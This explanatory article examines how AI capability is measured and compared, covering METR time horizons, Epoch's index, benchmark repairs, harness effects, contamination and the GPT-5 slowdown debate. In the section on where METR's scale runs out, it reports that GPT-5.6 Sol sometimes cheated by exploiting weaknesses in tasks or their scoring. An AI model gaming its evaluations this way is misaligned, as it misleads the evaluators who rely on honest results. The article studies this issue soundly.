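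METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* equates a slope of 0.25 with failure odds that rise by a factor of 1.28 each time the task length doubles. Since e<sup>0.25</sup> is about 1.28, doubling the length must reduce the bracket by exactly 1, so the logarithms are base 2. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also write METR's formula with base 2 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The average slope on the original tasks is roughly 0.6.

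GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes on the current tasks. For a one-hour task, log<sub>2</sub>(214/60) is 1.83. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 0.75, so GPT-5 should succeed about 75% of the time. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 33%. Both figures are approximate because GPT-5's slope may differ from the average.

The formula also implies that GPT-5 should complete tasks of about 43 minutes 80% of the time. This 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Natural logarithms would have given a ratio of about ten, so the agreement further supports the choice of base.

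A 75% chance of success for GPT-5 on one-hour tasks is an average across those tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its earlier estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

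Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. Someone who wants GPT-5 to do a particular task will learn more by trying the model on similar tasks than from its horizon.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers an alternative to the logistic curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would halve each time the task's length increased by one horizon. With a 214-minute horizon, it would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 21% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 75% and 33% on the logistic curve. The choice of curve therefore matters little at the 50% point but considerably for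 very reliable work or very long tasks.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table combines the original estimate for GPT-2 with figures that METR (2026) published in January 2026 for the current tasks. Mythos Preview was added later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | original tasks |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
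| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | outside the reliable range |

METR has since corrected an error in its calculations, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

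The intervals are wide, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap between 170 and 480 minutes. But the overlap overstates the uncertainty about which model is better, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

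One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A horizon measures a task's difficulty, though people commonly take it to be the time a model can work on its own. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### What each scale assumes

Both scales describe a model's overall ability with one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than it predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

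Despite such exceptions, the index captures most of the difference between models. Its formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It is a poor guide to specialised models, which can have a low index value and still excel at their speciality. Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and these are better for comparing models on one kind of work.

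The bigger difference between the scales is how they measure difficulty. On Epoch's index, a benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore include almost any test scored from 0 to 1, but the resulting number has no everyday meaning. METR's results are in minutes and hours, which are easy to understand, but its method requires knowing how long tasks take people, and it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

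Across METR's tasks as a whole, models succeed less often on longer tasks. In the original study, the correlation between a task's length (on a logarithmic scale) and the models' average success on it had a magnitude of 0.91. Length matters much less on some other tests. In a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7% right for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of its ability because length barely affects the difficulty. METR considers a horizon meaningless on a benchmark if the slope is below 0.25 for most models.

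Nguyen and Fithian found a similar weakness within METR's own tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

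Part of the reason may be that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That would make short tasks look longer without making them harder for a model.

The flat stretch affects comparisons with GPT-4, which is near the bottom of it. By METR's figures, the horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about three of those doublings were below 30 minutes. The seventeenfold increase in the horizon therefore probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

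However, Nguyen and Fithian got almost the same values as METR's horizons when they calculated the models' abilities without converting them into time and then rescaled the results. METR's figures may therefore measure ability better than they measure how long a task a model can do.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 features that make a task "messy", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. A horizon measured on these tasks is therefore probably longer than it would be on messier work, even in software.

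The two scales largely agree, although they measure difficulty differently. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability values into METR's horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's figures.

The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because any two measures that rise with each generation of models will be strongly correlated. But the combined index predicted horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

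METR fits a separate curve to each model, so testing a new model doesn't change an old one's time horizon. But Epoch fits all its models together, so new results can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

### Where METR's scale runs out

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. Its current set has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. When it added the early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

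Above that limit, the result depends heavily on the curve and on how METR treats a few attempts. METR (2026) had already noted in March that many reasonable variations of its analysis were possible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June, showed how much a single decision could matter. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting a weakness in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

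| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, a much bigger difference than METR measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The standard rule reasonably counts a cheating attempt as a failure, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But the model might have been able to succeed honestly, so the rule may underestimate its ability. Leaving out these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the interval then rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

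METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, it also considered the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

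## Why the measured gap to an old system changes

The measured gap between two models can change long after both are released. In January 2026, METR revised its time horizon estimates. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This raised the ratio between them from about 26 to 61, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI cited a factor of 25 for this gap, which matches the older estimates.

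The table gives some of the revised horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
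| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates fall within the old intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals allow for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept most of the old ones.

The revision narrowed some gaps. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had been 2.1 times GPT-5's and became 1.5 times. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had been well ahead of the March version, but after the revision they were almost level.

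The overall trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days (129–211) to 131 days (107–161), which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time became roughly 20% shorter, which METR describes as progress being 20% more rapid, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because the old versions had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a weakness that let models cheat. For 26 tasks, it changed its estimate of how long a person needs, which can shift a model's horizon even if the model passes and fails the same tasks.

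METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, as would happen if, for their length, the added short tasks were harder than the old ones and the added long tasks were easier.

### Corrections to the calculation

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fits a curve to each model's results. Its software had applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through its results drops to 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short.

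According to METR, correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to about 171 minutes, it would be 49 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes instead of 61 times.

The same analysis includes 11 other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was the most sensitive to the choice of method because the model was nearest the limit of METR's tasks.

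When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 instead of rising. Under the standard curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much flatter, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, which shortened the horizon.

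The task lengths are also uncertain. METR thinks 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It has probably overestimated many of the tasks listed as longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Adjusting for this might cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. METR found no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these alternatives would narrow the gap between the newest models and GPT-4, so METR's standard method probably makes that gap look somewhat too large.

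On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

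*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. But the 214 minutes come from the January task set, so the ratio reflects a change in tasks as well as a change in models.

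Both articles say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the chart METR published in March 2025 showed a doubling about every seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for models released since 2024, although the two figures may cover different periods.

### Models that testers can no longer run

In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so its results mix old and new estimates. Some of the other models were no longer available. Some had been so far behind the best models at release that new results were unlikely to affect the trend. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 again would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools.

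METR therefore kept the old estimates for those three in its long-term trend. Two of these estimates were already makeshift: the GPT-3 figure comes from a substitute model, davinci-002, and the GPT-2 figure relies on assumed scores of zero on the longer tasks. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 both before and after the revision, but this match is only weak confirmation because both trends use the same first three points.

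METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew it, but had to use its old test software. The 61-fold gap therefore compares GPT-4 on one test system with GPT-5 on another. The difference in software probably matters little, since GPT-4o had a horizon on the new tasks of 6 minutes with the old software and 5 with the new. If the new software lowered GPT-4's horizon similarly, testing both models on it would have made the gap slightly wider.

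### Changes behind one name

A developer can replace the version of a model that people use while keeping the model's name. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%. The study seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 was getting worse.

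The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". After trying numbers that weren't prime, they concluded that the snapshots were mostly guessing and that only their usual guess had changed. The programming result had a similar flaw. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, and the test failed its answers because of them, without checking whether the code solved the problem.

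Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that weren't prime. On the mixed set, the March snapshot scored 84% and the June snapshot 51%, about what guessing would give. The decline on this task seems real but much smaller than they first reported, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse in general. The change in behaviour matters to anyone using GPT-4 as a reference point, even if its ability stayed the same. A test that requires a fixed answer format could have given the two snapshots very different scores, and researchers might have reported both under the name "GPT-4".

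### Harnesses and late elicitation

In its January revision, METR also switched from Vivaria, test software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
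| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 13 times GPT-4o's when METR used Vivaria to run the tests and 27 times when it used Inspect. Much of that difference may be chance, because only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates under the two evaluation frameworks. Both models did better with Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools happened to suit them.

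Vivaria and Inspect gave almost the same results on the new tasks for the three models METR tried. The horizon for o3, for example, was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR concludes that the move explains little of the January revision. This seems right for the overall trend, but two modest changes in opposite directions can add up to a large shift in the gap between two models, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

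The effect can be far larger on other tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of the model's launch, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's notes and earlier steps. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. Someone who compares the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness would credit Astra with an advance that came partly from the software around it.

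Using the same harness for every model keeps the conditions equal, but it may suit some models better than others. A harness adapted to each model comes closer to showing what that model can do. METR takes the second approach. Before running the main tests, it tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses from several harnesses (including the developers' own programming tools), and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. An old model is at a disadvantage unless someone repeats this work for it.

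This effort to get a model's best performance is called *elicitation*, and people sometimes find a better method after a model's release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family. Adding "Let's think step by step" before its answer, without changing its parameters, raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on a harder set from 10.4% to 40.7%.

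A score from the week of a model's release is a lower limit on what the model can do. Tests of later models benefit from what people have since learned about prompting, and developers now train models to reason step by step without being told to. Some of the gap between an old model's original score and a new model's score may therefore come from better elicitation.

How much of the gap a better prompt would close depends on the task. Prompting can help an old model use knowledge and skills it already has, but no prompt will enable GPT-2 to attempt METR's longer tasks.

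### Test questions in the training data

A new model may also have an unfair advantage because its training text can include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called *contamination*, and it affects old and new models unequally. The training text of a model trained in 2025 may include questions first published in 2024, which can't be in the training text of a model trained in 2022.

METR checked for contamination by leaving out the tasks whose instructions and solutions were public, about 15% of the total. For most models, the 50% time horizon rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

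Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, the set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 always did. The success rate on another rose from 25% to 100%.

Other evidence suggests that memorisation did not cause the jump, though a jump like that would be consistent with it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. These tasks involve making a program run better or faster, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at such work elsewhere too. METR attributes the jump to the large effect that a handful of tasks can have on one model's horizon. Whatever the cause, the measured gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-4 is about 40% smaller on the private tasks, assuming that GPT-4's horizon hardly changes.

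### Repairing or replacing a test

When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers usually write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the new benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so nobody can draw a long-term trend through them. Repairing a benchmark can make its earlier and later scores just as hard to compare, and people are less likely to notice because the name stays the same.

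SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects, was for some time the standard test of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

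The two defects can combine. Suppose a faulty test accepts only solutions that use a particular function name, which the instructions never mention. A model that works from the instructions alone will usually fail, but one that has memorized the original solution will pass. Some of the gains near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark, and a researcher can't tell how much from the published scores alone. As a result, newer scores can't be reliably compared with older ones.

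Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath instead of retiring it, after a review addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected version of the hardest part, with 43 problems instead of 50. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% on the original set in July 2025 and 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, on the corrected set in September 2026.

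These figures come from different tests, but the repair can't explain most of the rise. Suppose 42% of the original problems in the hardest part had errors, and the best model of July 2025 had answered all of those problems correctly without getting credit. Its true score would still have been only 47%. The repair matters more when two models have similar scores. On a set of 43 problems, each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, so correcting two or three answers could reverse their order.

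### Keeping comparisons stable

The most direct remedy is to keep old models available. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic (2025) promised to store the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps future tests possible, but outsiders would still need Anthropic to run the model for them. OpenAI announces in advance when it will remove models from its API. Testers can use the notice to collect final results, but they can't run an old model on benchmarks written after the shutdown.

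Open weights give researchers access to a model, but they don't guarantee identical results. To test an open-weight model, METR has to find a company that runs it correctly and reliably without keeping a record of METR's private tasks. METR left GPT-2 out of the January re-estimate even though the model's parameters are public. To be useful for measurement, an archive would need to store a working harness with each model.

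Rerunning old and new models together removes more sources of error than any other remedy. If researchers run both on the same tasks in the same month, with the same scoring, a change in the test affects both. This takes a lot of work. METR needs over 1,000 runs per model, and the whole process usually takes one or two weeks. But researchers need to rerun only a few old models, spread across the range of ability, to see how far a revised scale has moved.

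METR still publishes its original series beside the current one, which helps readers avoid mixing them. Comparing the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 gives a 40-fold gap, which is found in neither series.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure that needs no tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text that it hasn't seen, so lower values are better. OpenAI published figures for its own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and he concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages.

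Perplexity can also shift for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 300 units. If the older model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the newer one into 90 longer tokens, their average errors per token are 3 and 3.3 units, so the newer model looks worse. Without a correction, this change would make the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look too small.

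Reporting a range is the easiest remedy, but readers often ignore the range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months before, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

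A gap between two models needs its own uncertainty range. The closest ends of METR's revised intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 17-fold apart, and the furthest ends are 300-fold apart. The real uncertainty from the choice of tasks is narrower than that, because the two models attempted largely the same tasks. METR could calculate it by repeatedly drawing a random selection of tasks and estimating both models' time horizons from each selection. Its published intervals come from separate draws for each model, and they don't include uncertainty from the choice of curve or harness.

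## The choice of comparison in the debate over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within days people were arguing about whether AI progress had slowed. They mostly agreed about GPT-5's test results but disagreed about progress because they compared it with different older models.

The table gives six such comparisons. The index values are Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026, and the last column uses METR's first series of time horizons, which covers models up to November 2025. METR's later revision widened the gap to GPT-4.

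| Earlier model | Time before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead on the index | GPT-5's time horizon as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 days | 5.6 points | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 month | 3.1 points | 1.2 |
| o3 | 4 months | 2.9 points | 1.5 |
| o1 | 8 months | 7.3 points | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9 months | 20.6 points | 15 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 29 months | 23.8 points | 26 |

GPT-5 was slightly better than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was nearly eight times as large as its lead over Grok 4. GPT-4o was fairly recent but only about 3 points better than GPT-4, so a ChatGPT user who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could get most of the improvement since GPT-4 in one step, while a user of o3 already had most of it.

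Users may not have got the same GPT-5 as the testers. Under that name, ChatGPT sent some requests to a fast model and others to one that reasons at length, and it could switch between them within one conversation. Willison (2025) passed on a complaint about this from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, who pointed to a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5 came first at a high reasoning setting, but at the minimal setting it ranked below the four-month-old GPT-4.1.

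### The case that progress had slowed

Early reviewers mostly compared GPT-5 with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the release, noted that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on several programming benchmarks and significantly worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw a "plateau", and Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. Wildeford found that GPT-5 outscored other models on a benchmark of research and analysis, but by less than the margin of error.

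Other critics argued that the step from GPT-4 was itself disappointing. Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked him which benchmarks he meant and published the answer in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Wilkins gave two examples but noted that models released years apart are hard to compare directly.

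| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

Critics also had an explanation for a slowdown. Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the large gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had made each model bigger and given it more text, but after GPT-4 this brought diminishing returns. They then turned to *post-training*, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport expected this to produce better products but no more large leaps. The computer scientist David Bader likewise said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that improvements were slowing and were less dramatic than in the first few releases.

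### Why 86% leaves no room for another 42 points

Wilkins's figures are accurate, but they can't support his conclusion. GPT-4 gained 42 percentage points on MMLU, leaving only 14 to gain, so even a perfect score from GPT-5 would have looked like a third of GPT-4's progress. On HumanEval, GPT-4 gained 67 points, leaving 33 to gain. GPT-5 gained 26.4 of those, eliminating 80% of GPT-4's errors.

The odds of a correct answer give a fairer comparison, because in Epoch's formula equal gains in ability multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, or 0.79 correct answers for each wrong one, and GPT-4 scored 86%, or 6.1 correct answers for each wrong one, about 7.8 times as many. Another gain in ability of the same size would multiply the odds by 7.8 again, to about 48, which corresponds to a score of 98%, only 12 points above GPT-4's.

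No OpenAI model of the time seems to have reached 98% on MMLU. OpenAI's o3 scored 93%, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 of a correct answer, roughly double GPT-4's. But scores near the maximum are poor evidence about ability. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, for example, a model that knew every subject perfectly would score only 95%. Saturation explains why MMLU couldn't have shown another 42-point gain, but proving that GPT-5 was a large advance takes evidence from harder tests.

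### The reply from Lovely and Epoch AI

Lovely objected that critics were "not comparing like with like", because they compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old but remembered GPT-4 as an advance over much older technology. He looked for benchmarks with room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97%.

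These are huge gains, but none of the four scores belongs to the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 Pro does more computation per answer than GPT-5. Harnesses for programming work also improved between 2023 and 2025, so part of the rise in the programming scores probably comes from better software around the model. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found that some of its problems were faulty and that models appeared to have seen some of its problems in training. Still, these defects seem unlikely to explain most of a rise from 2.8% to 65%.

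Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison and found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It chose widely cited benchmarks on which the older model had done badly. This avoids saturation but favours large gains, because a low starting score leaves plenty of room to improve and developers work hardest on the tests that people cite. Epoch accepts that its choice of benchmarks was subjective.

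It lists two other weaknesses. The missing scores for the first GPT-4 probably make the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look too small. Counting percentage points also treats a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to one from 50% to 55%, although the first rise is arguably harder.

METR's time horizons avoid most of these problems because they put all three models on one scale. By METR's original estimates, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The difference is too small to show a relative slowdown, though Lovely concedes that it suggests one. In the data that Epoch AI reproduces, the range for GPT-3 alone is about 4 to 15 seconds, so the 36-fold figure could easily be half or twice as large.

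There was a better reason to call the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 smaller, though it concerns the compute OpenAI used to train the model rather than the model's abilities. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pretraining compute and that GPT-5 had not. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-4 used about 68 times as much total training compute as GPT-3, and GPT-5 used about 3 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025.

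Transformer concluded that GPT-5 couldn't show that large increases in compute had stopped working, because OpenAI hadn't tried one. GPT-4.5, which a sceptic could cite as such an attempt, disappointed many people. But it wasn't a reasoning model, so it didn't show what a model of that size could do with the newer kind of post-training. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because post-training a very large one takes a lot of testing and data, and competition left little time for that.

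### Progress per year

How much a new model improves on the last one depends on how long a developer waits to release it. The top score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a new leader should be about 2 points ahead of the previous one if it arrives two months later, and about 34 points ahead if it arrives 29 months later. GPT-5 came out 58 days after the previous leader, o3-pro, and scored 2.5 points higher, which is almost exactly what steady progress would produce.

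Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* also argued, without the arithmetic, that progress had felt slower because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller.

Dividing by time also removes the apparent slowdown in METR's figures. The horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is about 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.5 months. It grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.3 months.

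Averages over such long periods don't show that the rate of progress changed within them. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o, in May 2024, then by 21.2 points in the 15 months to GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in about April 2024, from 8 points a year to 15. The exact figures are uncertain, but even the low end of the 90% interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3.1 times, is an acceleration. When critics announced a slowdown, the index was rising faster than it had in 2023.

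People's memories of early 2023 probably made this harder to notice. ChatGPT's first users got GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and could pay for GPT-4 fifteen weeks later. By METR's original estimates, that was roughly a ninefold increase in time horizon, from 36 seconds to a little over 5 minutes. But Lovely points out that ChatGPT used technology that was nearly a year old, and that OpenAI had a much better model when ChatGPT launched. The public therefore saw at least a year's progress in less than four months. No developer could have kept up that pace, and by the time GPT-5 came out, companies were releasing new models almost as soon as they had trained them.

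### Expectations and the name

Whether GPT-5 met expectations depends on whose expectations are used. According to Futurism, Altman promised in February 2025 that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Futurism thought GPT-5 fell far short, but by METR's measure OpenAI came close. Reviewers and heavy users couldn't feel a 25-fold improvement in August because they had already received most of it gradually, through o1, o3 and other companies' models.

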